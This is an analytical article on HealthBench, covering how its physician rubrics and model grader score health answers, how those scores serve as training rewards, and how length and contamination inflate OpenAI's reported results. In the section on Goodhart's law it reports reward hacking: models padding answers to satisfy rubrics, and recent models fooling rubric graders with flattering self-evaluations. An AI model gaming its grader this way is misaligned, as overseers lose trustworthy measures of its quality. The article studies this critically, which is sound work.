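# When health rubrics become training targets: what HealthBench scores show

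## How HealthBench scores an answer, and how a score becomes a target

HealthBench is a public test of how well the AI language models behind chatbots answer health questions. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, released it in May 2025 after building it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. The model being tested writes the next reply in each of 5,000 conversations, and a second language model checks each reply against statements that physicians wrote for that conversation (for example, "tells the user to call an ambulance"). Each of the 48,562 distinct statements is worth a certain number of points, and a model's score is roughly the share of the available points that its replies earn.

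Most older medical tests were multiple-choice exams. Ethan Goh, who runs an AI evaluation group at Stanford, wrote in a post quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* that models were already scoring close to 100% on those. A free-text test with automatic marking was an obvious step forward, but once a program can score any health answer, a developer can train a model to raise that score. Developers have since reported large gains on HealthBench, and lists of criteria like HealthBench's are now used as a training signal. A higher score may therefore mean that a model's health answers are better, that they fit the marking scheme better, or both.

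### The conversations and their criteria

A language model wrote most of the HealthBench conversations. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests that includes HealthBench, OpenAI's pipeline worked from physicians' lists and filtered out examples that were weak on relevance, realism or consistency before physicians wrote criteria for the rest. Other conversations came from people trying to make models fail. The imagined users include laypeople and clinicians, and they write in 49 languages.

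A criterion is a statement that is either true or false of a reply and carries positive or negative points. The full list of criteria for one conversation is its rubric. According to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation of a public reimplementation of the test, 39% of criteria concern completeness, 33% accuracy, 16% awareness of context (such as noticing that information is missing), 8% communication and 4% following instructions. The conversations fall into seven themes. Global health, where good advice depends on what the local clinic can offer, is the largest with 1,097 conversations. Emergencies account for 482.

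Those percentages understate how much of the test is about including content. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort criteria by what they check. On HealthBench, 76.1% of the weight went to criteria that a reply meets by including something, such as a fact, a warning or a referral. Another 22.5% went to criteria that require a claim to be correct or something to be absent.

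### From verdicts to a score

The marking falls to a language model called the grader; OpenAI used its own GPT-4.1. The grader receives the conversation, the reply and a single criterion, and returns a verdict of met or not met. A separate call handles the next criterion, and so on down the rubric. For one reply, the calculation that Inspect Evals document is:

score = (points of all criteria met, negative ones included) ÷ (sum of all positive points)

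The model's overall result is the mean of these scores over all conversations, cut off at 0 and 1.

Suppose a user has taken ibuprofen for back pain for ten days, has noticed black stools, and asks whether that is normal. An invented rubric of five criteria, applied to two replies, might come out like this:

| Criterion | Points | Short reply | Long reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that black stools can mean bleeding and need medical care today | +10 | met | met |
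| Tells the user to stop the ibuprofen | +7 | met | met |
| Asks about blood thinners or past ulcers | +5 | not met | met |
| Mentions harmless causes, such as iron tablets | +3 | not met | met |
| Suggests another anti-inflammatory drug for the back pain | −6 | not met | met |
| **Points earned, out of 25** | | 17 | 19 |
| **Score** | | 0.68 | 0.76 |

The short reply says in two sentences that this could be bleeding and that the user should stop the ibuprofen and see a doctor today. The long reply fills a page and ends with a section on back pain that recommends naproxen, which also raises the risk of bleeding. The short reply scores lower, though a doctor would probably rather the user read that one.

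The weights here are invented, and the short reply would win if the −6 were −9. Whatever the weights, though, extra sentences can add points, and the formula doesn't penalize length itself. (OpenAI later began reporting scores with a correction for length.) An error lowers the score only if a physician foresaw it and wrote a criterion for it; without its fifth line, this rubric would give the long reply a perfect 1.0. The formula mostly rewards coverage, the weighted share of a rubric's criteria that a reply satisfies.

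That may help to explain an odd result from the original study. Physicians who wrote replies without AI help scored 0.13, according to figures reproduced by Inspect Evals, while physicians who could see and edit replies from the April 2025 models scored 0.48, about the same as those models alone. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* reports OpenAI's interpretation that models "already outperform experts in writing responses" to these examples. OpenAI may be right, but a busy doctor's habit of answering in three lines would also produce a low score, and we can't distinguish between these explanations from the score alone.

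A HealthBench score also depends on the grader. In *HealthBench-Psych*, Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used three different graders to score 20 models' replies to the 610 mental-health conversations in HealthBench. The rankings barely changed, but the scores did. Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores were 0.077 above the average of the three graders and Claude Haiku 4.5's were 0.045 below it. That gap of 0.12 is about the difference between first and fifteenth place in the same ranking. When the team used OpenAI's own grader and settings, they reproduced a published score almost exactly (0.157 against 0.16). Two HealthBench scores can therefore be safely compared only if the same grader produced both, and an unexplained difference of a few points between two companies' reports means very little.

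Most reports include two smaller versions alongside the full test. HealthBench Hard keeps 1,000 conversations on which models did badly; the best model at launch, OpenAI's o3, scored 32% there. HealthBench Consensus keeps 3,671 conversations and scores them only on 34 behaviours, such as sending an emergency to hospital, that several physicians agreed were right for the case. Its scores are less noisy but leave much less room for improvement. On Hard, the cut-off at zero begins to affect results. Flathers and colleagues report exactly 0.000 for the old GPT-3.5 Turbo on the mental-health part of Hard, with a confidence interval of zero width. The model's average was negative before the cut-off, and the reported score doesn't show how far below zero it was.

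### Training on a rubric

Reinforcement learning is training in which a model produces replies and an algorithm adjusts it towards those that earn more reward. In mathematics the reward can be simple, because a program can check the final answer. Health advice has no such check, and a rubric offers a substitute. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, describe a loop that is now typical:

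1. The model writes several replies to one question. Gunjal and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, write 16.
2. A grader (GPT-4o-mini in their case) compares each reply with the criteria for that question.
3. A short program adds up the points, which gives one number per reply: the rubric reward.
4. The training algorithm changes the model's internal weights so that replies with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.

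Then the loop moves to the next question, and it repeats this many thousands of times.

In a smaller example, a model writes four replies to the ibuprofen question instead of 16. One only tells the user to stop the drug (0.28), one only advises urgent care (0.40), and the other two are the short and long replies from the table (0.68 and 0.76). The average score is 0.53. Training makes both of the better replies more likely, which is good because both contain the advice that matters. But it reinforces the long reply most, including what it says about naproxen. After enough questions like this, a model will have learned both to mention bleeding and to write page-long replies.

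The exact formula varies between papers. Mahmoud and colleagues also give a reply credit for each negative criterion it avoids, and divide by the total of all points, ignoring sign, so the reward always lies between 0 and 1. The short reply then earns 23 of 31 (0.74) and the long one 25 of 31 (0.81). For any single rubric, this only shifts and rescales the HealthBench score, so the replies keep the same order.

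The training loop measures a reply's quality only through the grader's verdicts. Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish two ways those verdicts can fail to reflect quality. In the first, the grader credits a criterion that the reply does not really meet. A better grader fixes this problem but not the second, in which the grader judges every criterion correctly but the rubric leaves out something important.

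### Goodhart's law, with examples from medicine

HealthBench scores have become a target for developers, whether or not anyone trains on them directly. OpenAI meant the benchmark to influence what developers build, and its announcement mentioned giving them "incentives to continuously improve performance". When GPT-5 came out three months later, coverage such as Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI's Sam Altman touts benefit of GPT-5 for healthcare* noted that it had beaten every earlier OpenAI model on the test. By 2026, Flathers and colleagues could cite documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in which HealthBench was the core of the health testing.

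The standard worry about such numbers is Goodhart's law. In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces the better-known wording, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target, to Keith Hoskin in 1996, and its popularity to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

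Goodhart's law is too strong if taken literally, since many targets do some good. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the outcome depends on how the gap between the measure and the goal is distributed. They distinguish a weak version of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless, from a strong version, in which it does harm. Harm is more likely when the gap has a long tail, meaning that mismatches are occasionally enormous. This can happen in medicine, where an otherwise thorough answer can include a lethal dose.

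Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, split the law into four mechanisms.

A regressional failure occurs when the measure equals the goal plus some noise, so selecting the highest scores also selects for luck. In the US hospital rankings examined by *Reproducibility of Hospital Rankings*, 70% of hospitals moved to a different tenth of the table between two overlapping reporting periods, far more than real changes in care could explain. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, penalises hospitals whose patients return too often. *Association Between Financial Incentives in Medicare's Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* estimates that 35% to 48% of the improvement in penalised hospitals, depending on the condition, was regression to the mean, meaning that they had looked bad partly by chance and would have looked better next time anyway.

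*Extremal* failures happen when a measure tracks the goal over its usual range but stops tracking it once someone pushes it outside that range. Doctors treating diabetes watch HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average sugar levels over recent months. The ACCORD trial assigned 10,251 patients either to an unusually low target (below 6%) or to a conventional one (7.0% to 7.9%). *Revisiting clinical trials on glycemic control and cardiovascular risk* reports that the investigators stopped the low-target treatment early, after 3.6 years, because 257 patients in that group had died, against 203 in the other. Dangerously low blood sugar was also about three times as common in the low-target group (16.2% against 5.1%), according to *Glucose control and cardiovascular outcomes*. The extra drugs, rather than the low readings themselves, may have caused the harm, in which case the example belongs partly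 under the next heading.

In the *causal* case, the measure and the goal are correlated, but changing the measure does not move the goal. People with more HDL, the "good" cholesterol, have fewer heart attacks, so several companies developed drugs that raised HDL. *Hyperalphalipoproteinemia and Beyond* reports that dalcetrapib, anacetrapib and evacetrapib did not lower cardiovascular risk in trials, and that the developers of torcetrapib abandoned it after an excess of deaths. In an older case, doctors prescribed drugs to suppress extra heartbeats after a heart attack, because these are a warning sign of sudden death. A 1989 trial found that two of the drugs caused more sudden deaths, according to the *JCS/JHRS 2020 Guideline on Pharmacotherapy of Cardiac Arrhythmias*.

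For language models, length is the obvious proxy for quality, because informative answers tend to be long. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example that selecting answers with a reward that has picked up on length makes them longer without making them better.

A measure fails adversarially when someone with other aims manipulates it. In 2009 New Zealand set a target that 95% of emergency patients should leave the department within six hours. *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target* (Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues, 2019) studied four hospitals and found that all of them gamed the target. Staff stopped the clock while patients were still there, or moved patients to short-stay units next door. The records showed this. About a tenth of patients with recorded stays of 360 to 369 minutes should have had exactly 360, but at one hospital 24% did. The gaming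 grew after the target had already produced its real improvements in how the departments worked.

Whether a model in training counts as an adversary depends partly on how "adversary" is defined. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* judged the models of 2022 too weak to manipulate their reward on purpose. In 2025 work cited by Mahmoud and colleagues, more recent models fooled rubric graders with flattering evaluations of their own answers. A model can do this without intending to, because if such a passage earns points, training makes it more likely.

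### Four routes from a benchmark to a model

A public test can raise a model's score on it in several ways, and these lead to different expectations about how the model would score on a test created after its training.

The crudest problem is contamination, where test conversations or their criteria end up in the training data. OpenAI put all of HealthBench online, so its contents can enter a training set by accident, through a web scrape, or by design. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026), for instance, trains on 4,000 of the conversations and tests on the other 1,000. This is a reasonable way to compare training methods, but such a model's score on all 5,000 would be worthless, and even the held-out 1,000 share their authors and house style with the training conversations.

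If contamination explains a gain, the gain should mostly disappear on new conversations, even those created in the same way as the old ones. *LiveMedBench* (2026), which keeps adding recent clinical cases, reports a similar pattern in 38 models, which did consistently worse on cases dated after their training data ended. Memorisation of older cases could explain that drop, but so could changes in medical knowledge or harder recent cases, and the dates alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

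A developer can also write new rubrics in the same form as HealthBench's and train on those. Gunjal and colleagues did this with about 20,000 medical questions, using GPT-4o to write a rubric of 7 to 20 items for each. In their best version, the grader read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating. This version scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench (in relative terms) than the same model trained on a grader's plain 1-to-10 rating. But GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the test, so part of the gain may come from fitting that grader's tendencies. The training probably taught something useful too, because a parallel run on science questions gained up to 7% on a multiple-choice exam, which uses no rubric and where padding doesn't raise the score.

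Gains made this way should persist on new conversations as long as the new test uses the same kind of rubric, and they should be largest under the same grader. They should shrink under a different grader, and may disappear when a judge compares two replies for overall quality without seeing a rubric.

A HealthBench score can also become a target through selection, without any training on rubrics. A company that builds ten versions of a model and ships the one with the best score is selecting partly for luck. Inspect Evals reports standard errors of about 0.02 on samples of 250 conversations, so the best of ten equally good versions would look about 0.03 better than it is. On the full 5,000 conversations, the same effect is less than 0.01, which is too small to explain the gains that developers advertise.

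Selection for style is a more serious problem than luck. If the versions differ in how much they write, or in how readily they add warnings and follow-up questions, the score will favour the fuller style every time. Unlike an advantage from luck, which disappears on a fresh test, this one carries over to any test that rewards coverage, though a length penalty should reduce it.

The last route to a higher score is for the model to improve at what HealthBench is meant to measure, such as recognising an emergency, asking for a missing fact, or getting a dose right. The improvement should then appear on new conversations, with other graders, and when clinicians who have never seen a rubric judge the answers. The model should also make fewer errors, including ones that nobody thought to list. A score can rise by this route and the others at once. For example, a model may learn from a rubric to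 ask about blood thinners, which makes it better, and also learn to write too much.

A fresh test built exactly like HealthBench would therefore expose contamination and lucky selection but little else. A model could do well on it through better medical judgement or by having learned to satisfy rubrics in general. To distinguish the two, the new test has to judge answers differently, by penalising length, using an unrelated grader, counting errors or judging without a rubric. Even then, a low score proves little on its own, because a harder test lowers every model's score. Comparing a trained model with its base model, the same model before the training in question, is more informative, provided both take the new test under the same rules.

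## OpenAI's models on OpenAI's benchmark in 2025

OpenAI's own models made the first large gains on HealthBench. In August 2025 the company published scores for ten of its models in two documents. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) covers two models that anyone can download, and the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published two days later, covers the new flagship. Both give results only for finished models, not base models.

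### The scores

OpenAI reports percentages, so a score of 59.8 below means 0.598 on the scale used earlier. GPT-4o and GPT-5 main answer straight away. The others are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before answering.

| Model | Released | HealthBench | Hard | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 32.0 | 0.0 | 88.7 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 41.8 | 7.9 | 91.5 |
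| o4-mini | April 2025 | 50.1 | 17.5 | 91.8 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 59.8 | 31.6 | 92.8 |
| *HealthBench becomes public* | *May 2025* | | | |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5 August 2025 | 42.5 | 10.8 | 82.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5 August 2025 | 57.6 | 30.0 | 89.9 |
| GPT-5 main | 7 August 2025 | 54.3 | 25.5 | 94.3 |
| GPT-5 thinking | 7 August 2025 | 67.2 | 46.2 | 95.7 |

OpenAI treats GPT-5 thinking as the successor to o3 and GPT-5 main as the successor to GPT-4o. On that pairing, the gains on the full test are 7.4 and 22.3 points, both far larger than the sampling noise on 5,000 conversations. (GPT-4o's true average on Hard was probably below zero, so GPT-5 main's gain there may be larger than it looks.)

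Some of these models compare less well with earlier ones on Consensus than on the full test. gpt-oss-20b beats GPT-4o by 10.5 points on the full test but loses to it by 6.1 on Consensus. gpt-oss-120b beats o1 by 15.8 points on the full test but is slightly behind it on Consensus. The gpt-oss models must be gaining their extra points outside the agreed behaviours, from the much longer list of things that individual physicians wanted a reply to contain. GPT-5 thinking doesn't have this problem. It misses 4.3% of the Consensus credit, compared with 7.2% for o3.

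The gpt-oss models also have a setting for how long they reason before answering, and OpenAI published scores at each level. Going from low to high effort raises gpt-oss-120b's score from 53.0 to 57.6 on the full test and from 22.8 to 30.0 on Hard, but lowers it from 90.6 to 89.9 on Consensus, which covers behaviours that physicians agreed about. For gpt-oss-20b, the full score rises by two points while Consensus falls from 84.9 to 82.6. Each model's training is the same at every level, so the larger model's 4.6-point gain on the full test, more than half of the gap between o3 and GPT-5 thinking, comes from the setting alone.

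### What came before the public release

GPT-5 thinking scored 35.2 points higher than GPT-4o, and o3 had already scored 27.8 points higher. OpenAI released o3 a month before it published HealthBench, so o3's training data cannot have included the public files. Accidental scraping of the published test therefore cannot explain most of the gain.

o3 scored 32% on Hard when the benchmark launched and 31.6% in August. OpenAI took its comparison figures from the latest versions of live models, so the later version of o3 could have had more training, but any update made no visible difference to the score.

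OpenAI had HealthBench much earlier than the public did. Karan Singhal, who leads health AI at OpenAI, said in an early 2026 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Universal Medical Intelligence*, that the company had worked with its group of about 260 physicians for roughly two years. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* mentions early tests from September 2024 in which doctors could improve on older models' replies. If the tests date from September 2024, and not just the models, OpenAI was using HealthBench conversations seven months before it released o3.

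So o3's release date rules out only contamination from the public files. OpenAI could still have trained o3 on criteria that the same physicians wrote for other conversations, or used an internal copy of HealthBench to pick the best of several versions. There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the test itself, but the dates alone don't rule that out either.

gpt-oss-120b has a knowledge cutoff of June 2024, eleven months before HealthBench's public release, and it came within 2.2 points of o3. But the cutoff applies to the initial training text, and OpenAI gives no dates for the problems used in later stages. Those stages used reinforcement learning techniques similar to o3's, which may be why the two models score alike.

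GPT-5 is different because it came out three months after HealthBench. Its last stages of training may still have been under way in May 2025, so whether leakage contributed to the final 7.4 points depends on what OpenAI did to prevent it.

### What OpenAI disclosed about training

The GPT-5 card describes the training data in one paragraph, which lists the public internet, partners, users, human trainers and researchers as sources. OpenAI mentions filters for data quality, personal information and harmful content, but none for test questions. The company says it "leveled up" performance in three common uses, health, writing and coding, but doesn't explain how. The gpt-oss card is vaguer. It describes the later training data as problems from "coding, math, science, and more", without saying whether health was included.

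OpenAI discloses more about other tests in the same documents. It evaluated gpt-oss on a held-out portion of a set of programming problems. For GPT-5, it used 350 virology questions that it calls fully held out, and on a laboratory-protocol test it blocked certain websites and checked the models' browsing for cheating. The cards contain no equivalent statement for HealthBench. That could be an oversight in a short section of a long document, but readers have no basis for assuming that OpenAI kept the test conversations out of training.

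They also don't disclose whether rubrics like HealthBench's served as rewards. OpenAI did disclose that, to make GPT-5 less sycophantic, it scored replies for flattery and used the score as a reward in training. Using physicians' criteria in the same way would have been an obvious step, but the card doesn't show whether OpenAI took it.

Later statements go further, although they describe practice in 2026 and may not apply to GPT-5. Singhal told The Cognitive Revolution that a small circle of close advisers was responsible for "translating all of that into evals and model training data", where "all of that" is the collective opinion of the physicians. Singhal also said that OpenAI both trains and evaluates on fitting the reply to the user's level of expertise, which is the subject of a HealthBench theme with 919 conversations. On its own podcast, OpenAI claimed to integrate health into every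 phase of training. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) says that physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example replies and that their feedback is turned into rubrics with which researchers measure responses, but it doesn't mention rewards.

Most likely, OpenAI used physicians' judgements in some form to train GPT-5, and some of them concerned the same qualities that HealthBench scores. This would be a sensible way to train a health model, but it would also mean that the 2025 scores partly measure how well OpenAI's models had learned the preferences of OpenAI's physicians.

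### The developer as test author

OpenAI decided what counts as a good answer on HealthBench, supplied the grader, ran its own models and announced the results. Singhal's team built the test and, according to Fierce Healthcare, is also responsible for improving ChatGPT's health answers. An OpenAI spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that many of the physicians who helped develop ChatGPT Health, introduced in January 2026, had also worked on HealthBench.

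OpenAI's models could gain an advantage on HealthBench even if nobody cheats. Suppose the physicians like replies that ask a follow-up question and end with advice on when to see a doctor. They will write criteria for both, and they will also favour both when they compare draft replies for the product team. A model trained on those comparisons will do well on HealthBench without having seen any of its conversations. The higher score is deserved if the physicians are right about what patients need, but it exaggerates OpenAI's lead over companies that hired different doctors to the extent that it reflects only the physicians' stylistic preferences. Singhal told The Cognitive Revolution that OpenAI's models scored about 40% on Hard and competitors' models scored in the 20% range, which is consistent with either explanation.

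August 2026 results from Flathers and colleagues suggest that any such advantage did not last. On the mental-health part of HealthBench, models from four companies were statistically tied for first place, and Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had the highest score under every grader, including OpenAI's. But rival developers had had access to the test for over a year by then, and they could also have learned which kinds of answers score well.

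The grader looks like the least worrying part of this arrangement. *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025) compared several graders' verdicts with physicians' on HealthBench's own set of checked examples. GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians most, scoring 0.709 on a scale where 1 is perfect, followed closely by the open models Kimi-K2 (0.693) and Qwen3-235B (0.681). Outsiders choosing a grader in 2025 might well have picked GPT-4.1 too. Flathers and colleagues checked whether graders favour models from their own company. After correcting for each grader's general strictness, they found that the effect was indistinguishable from zero for all three graders, and that GPT-4.1 was on the strict side.

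The best reply to the charge of bias is that OpenAI published everything needed to check its work. Anyone can read the criteria, decide whether they are reasonable, and run the test. Nigam Shah, the chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, told Fierce Healthcare that an open dataset of this kind was "a great first step". This openness is a strength that many companies' internal tests lack. But rerunning the test can only confirm whether a model earns the reported score, not how it earned it or whether the points are for the right things. Publication also makes the scores less informative about models trained afterwards.

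### Reruns by outsiders

Outsiders have checked little of the 2025 series. No one seems to have published a rerun of o3, gpt-oss-120b or GPT-5 on the whole test with OpenAI's grader. This is most surprising for gpt-oss-120b, because its weights are public and the main obstacle is the price of about 50,000 calls to GPT-4.1.

The existing results cover older or newer models, one part of the test, or different graders. The near-exact match by Flathers and colleagues was for GPT-4.1 on all of HealthBench Hard. *InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025), a paper on training with rubrics, gives a somewhat lower figure for the same model and grader, apparently also on Hard. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026), in *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge*, tested GPT-5.2, a successor to GPT-5.

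| Outside run | Model and version of the test | Grader | Their score | OpenAI's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flathers and colleagues | GPT-4.1, Hard | GPT-4.1 | 15.7 | 16 |
| *InfiMed-ORBIT* | GPT-4.1, apparently Hard | GPT-4.1 | 13.2 | 16 |
| Inspect Evals | GPT-4o, full | GPT-4o mini | 32 | 32 |
| Inspect Evals | GPT-3.5 Turbo, full | GPT-4o mini | 22 | 16 |
| Mandarapu and Kunkunuru | GPT-5.2, full | GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 46.5 | 67.2 (GPT-5 thinking) |

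The first two rows suggest that OpenAI's procedure is reproducible to within about three points. The exact match for GPT-4o is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same substitute grader scored GPT-3.5 Turbo six points too high. A cheaper grader can also distort comparisons between models. In *InfiMed-ORBIT*, replacing GPT-4.1 with gpt-oss-120b as the grader raised one small model's score from 5.2 to 10.6 but left another's unchanged at 13.1.

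In the last row, a newer model scored about 20 points below its predecessor's official result, but the tests differed too much for this to count as a failed replication. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru used a second grader from another company and kept only conversations with a single user message. On Consensus, their score for GPT-5.2 was 90.9, much closer to OpenAI's 95.7 for GPT-5 thinking. They also argue that the full test allows scores of at most about 47, because the "ideal" replies in the dataset score no higher. However, the formula sets no such ceiling, and a reply that covers more than the ideal one can meet more criteria.

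Length may be part of the explanation. In the section of the GPT-5 card on dangerous capabilities, OpenAI notes that it ran those tests at the model's maximum verbosity, a setting above anything available to outside developers, and warns that verbosity can change results. The health section doesn't specify the setting. If it was the same one, then outsiders would be testing a terser model on a benchmark that mostly rewards coverage, and they should expect lower scores. (OpenAI later recomputed GPT-5's scores with its length correction.)

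*Health-SCORE* (2026) tests GPT-5, but only on the theme of health-data tasks, such as writing up clinical notes. GPT-5 scored 0.64 on accuracy and 0.23 on context awareness with GPT-4.1 as the grader, and almost the same with o3. The researchers then gave GPT-5 their own general health criteria as guidance, without further training. Its accuracy rose only to 0.69, but its context awareness score more than doubled, to 0.50. A model that already has the medical knowledge can therefore do better on a good part of what HealthBench measures just by learning what the graders look for.

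### Error rates at the GPT-5 launch

Besides the scores, the GPT-5 system card gives three error rates. One is for false statements in difficult conversations, one for failing to inform the user properly when a situation may be urgent, and one for ignoring local conditions such as which diseases are common. Here they are with the models in order of their overall score:

| Model | HealthBench score | False statements (%) | Urgent situations (%) | Local conditions (%) |
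|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.0 | 15.8 | 20.6 | 13.7 |
| o1 | 41.8 | 11.1 | 18.5 | 7.1 |
| o4-mini | 50.1 | 11.9 | 11.2 | 10.3 |
| GPT-5 main | 54.3 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 5.3 |
| o3 | 59.8 | 12.9 | 3.4 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5 thinking | 67.2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

Errors in urgent situations mostly fall as the HealthBench score rises. They dropped from 18.5% to 3.4% between o1 and o3, an improvement that could save lives. But the rate of false statements rose slightly between those two models while the overall score rose by 18 points, so the score alone would not have shown that o3 was no more truthful than o1. GPT-5 main scored lower than o3 but made less than a third as many false statements. That drop came with a new generation of models, and OpenAI says that reducing such errors was a focus of GPT-5's training.

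OpenAI calculated all three rates from subsets of HealthBench's own conversations and criteria, so they are not a separate check on the benchmark. ICT&health's *How well does OpenAI’s GPT-5 answer health questions?* obscured this by presenting the fall from 15.8% to 1.6% as a change in hallucination rates for medical questions generally.

OpenAI also ran a factuality check independent of HealthBench. It used prompts on all subjects, representative of real ChatGPT use, and a language model with web access checked the replies for factual errors. Human reviewers agreed with the model's verdicts 75% of the time. Replies with at least one major error were 78% less common for GPT-5 thinking than for o3, and 44% less common for GPT-5 main than for GPT-4o. In the same comparisons, the share of individual claims that were wrong was 65% lower for GPT-5 thinking and 26% lower for GPT-5 main.

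Padding can't easily explain those results. Adding many safe, true sentences lowers a model's error rate per claim, but it also gives each reply more chances to contain a mistake, and the share of replies with a mistake fell too. More knowledge doesn't seem to be the main reason either. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions without web access, GPT-5 thinking answered 55% correctly and o3 54%. GPT-5 thinking answered 40% wrongly, compared with 46% for o3, because it sometimes declined to answer.

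Factual accuracy improved along with the HealthBench score, but not in proportion to it. GPT-5 main gained three times as many HealthBench points over its predecessor as GPT-5 thinking did, but its reduction in major errors was much smaller. Two pairs of models are too few to establish a pattern. OpenAI also didn't report the health prompts separately, so the 78% could be higher or lower for questions about symptoms and drug doses.

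## GPT-5.1 and the correction for answer length

By early 2026 OpenAI had noticed that answer length was distorting its HealthBench results. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) reports nearly equal scores for GPT-5.4 (62.6) and its predecessor GPT-5.2 (63.3), but notes "major length differences" between their answers. GPT-5.4's answers averaged 3,311 characters and GPT-5.2's averaged 2,676, so GPT-5.4 wrote about a hundred more words per answer without scoring higher. GPT-5.4 also asked users for missing information much less often.

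Seven weeks later, OpenAI began to correct for length. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) explains that longer answers "have more opportunities to satisfy positive rubric criteria", and that length can raise scores "without underlying improvements in usability and safety in real-world use". It grants that some long answers are better because the extra information is valuable. Since then, OpenAI has used a length-adjusted score as its headline figure, with the raw score and the average length in brackets.

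### How the correction works

An answer of 2,000 characters, or roughly 330 English words, keeps its raw score. For every 500 characters beyond that, OpenAI subtracts 2.99 points on HealthBench, 3.92 on HealthBench Hard and 0.20 on HealthBench Consensus, all on the 0–100 scale. Shorter answers gain points at the same rate. For the full test:

adjusted score = raw score − 2.99 × (length in characters − 2,000) ÷ 500

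To find these rates, OpenAI ran several of its own models at different verbosity settings and fitted a straight line to the results. A verbosity setting changes the length of a model's answers but not its knowledge, so the slope should reflect how extra text affects the score, not any tendency of better models to write more.

The length correction lowers the score of GPT-5.1, the first successor to GPT-5, from 64.2 to 50.9. Its answers averaged 4,222 characters, which is 2,222 over the reference length of 2,000. The correction subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters over that length, or 13.3 points in this case (4.44 × 2.99).

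The correction also reverses the order of the two ibuprofen replies from the first section. Suppose the short reply, which scored 68, has 200 characters, and the page-long one, which scored 76 despite recommending naproxen, has 3,500. The short reply rises to 78.8 and the long one falls to 67.0. But if the long reply's author cuts it to 1,500 characters and keeps everything that earned or lost points, it scores 79.0. It then narrowly beats the short reply while still recommending naproxen, because the correction adjusts only for length.

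The length correction doesn't penalize padding much, either. A 100-character sentence lowers the score by 0.6 points. On that 25-point rubric, meeting even the three-point criterion about harmless causes adds 12 points to the score, so a sentence with more than a one-in-twenty chance of meeting such a criterion still raises the expected score. To maximize the adjusted score, a model should drop its introductions and repetitions but keep most of its speculative warnings.

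Extra text adds far fewer points on Consensus, which covers behaviours that physicians agreed on, than on the full test, partly because recent models have little left to gain on Consensus. They miss only 4 or 5 points on it, so the rate of 0.20 is about a twentieth of what remains. They miss around 40 points on the full test, so the rate of 2.99 is about a thirteenth. Length still helps less on Consensus by this measure, but the difference is much smaller than the one between the raw rates.

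### Five models in a new order

OpenAI recalculated its earlier models' scores for the April card. "GPT-5" here is evidently the model the launch card called GPT-5 thinking.

| Model | HealthBench, raw | Characters | HealthBench, adjusted | Hard, raw | Characters | Hard, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63.1 | 2,904 | 57.7 | 41.6 | 2,880 | 34.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 64.2 | 4,222 | 50.9 | 41.4 | 4,049 | 25.4 |
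| GPT-5.2 | 60.7 | 2,645 | 56.8 | 38.9 | 2,585 | 34.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.7 | 2,275 | 54.0 | 30.3 | 2,161 | 29.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 2,313 | 56.5 | 33.8 | 2,289 | 31.5 |

GPT-5.1 has the highest raw score of the five models on the full test and the lowest adjusted score. It scored 1.1 points higher than GPT-5 but wrote 1,318 more characters, so any penalty above 0.42 points per 500 characters puts it behind GPT-5. This holds even if OpenAI's estimate of the penalty is several times too high. Its last place is less certain, because it falls below GPT-5.4 only if the penalty is above about 2.2 points per 500 characters.

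In the table, GPT-5.5 doesn't beat GPT-5 on either test, before or after the correction, even though it came out eight months later. On Hard it scores 31.5 against 34.7. Length can't explain this, since the penalty would have to be 6.6 points per 500 characters, not 3.92, for GPT-5.5 to match GPT-5. OpenAI describes GPT-5.5's results as "generally improved", which is true compared with GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.4's scores had fallen, and GPT-5.5 recovered only part of the drop.

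The correction for answer length changes each model's Consensus score by less than one point. The adjusted scores of all five models lie between 94.4 and 96.3.

GPT-5's score on HealthBench Hard fell from 46.2 at launch to 41.6 when OpenAI recalculated the raw score in April, and to 34.7 after the correction for length. (The April card also lists a 46.2 for GPT-5, but that is its adjusted score on HealthBench Professional.) The length correction accounts for 6.9 points of the decline. The earlier drop of 4.6 points is harder to interpret because OpenAI had switched to an updated implementation of HealthBench and retested the latest versions of its older models, so the test and the model may both have changed. GPT-5's answers may also have become shorter, but OpenAI did not publish their average length at launch.

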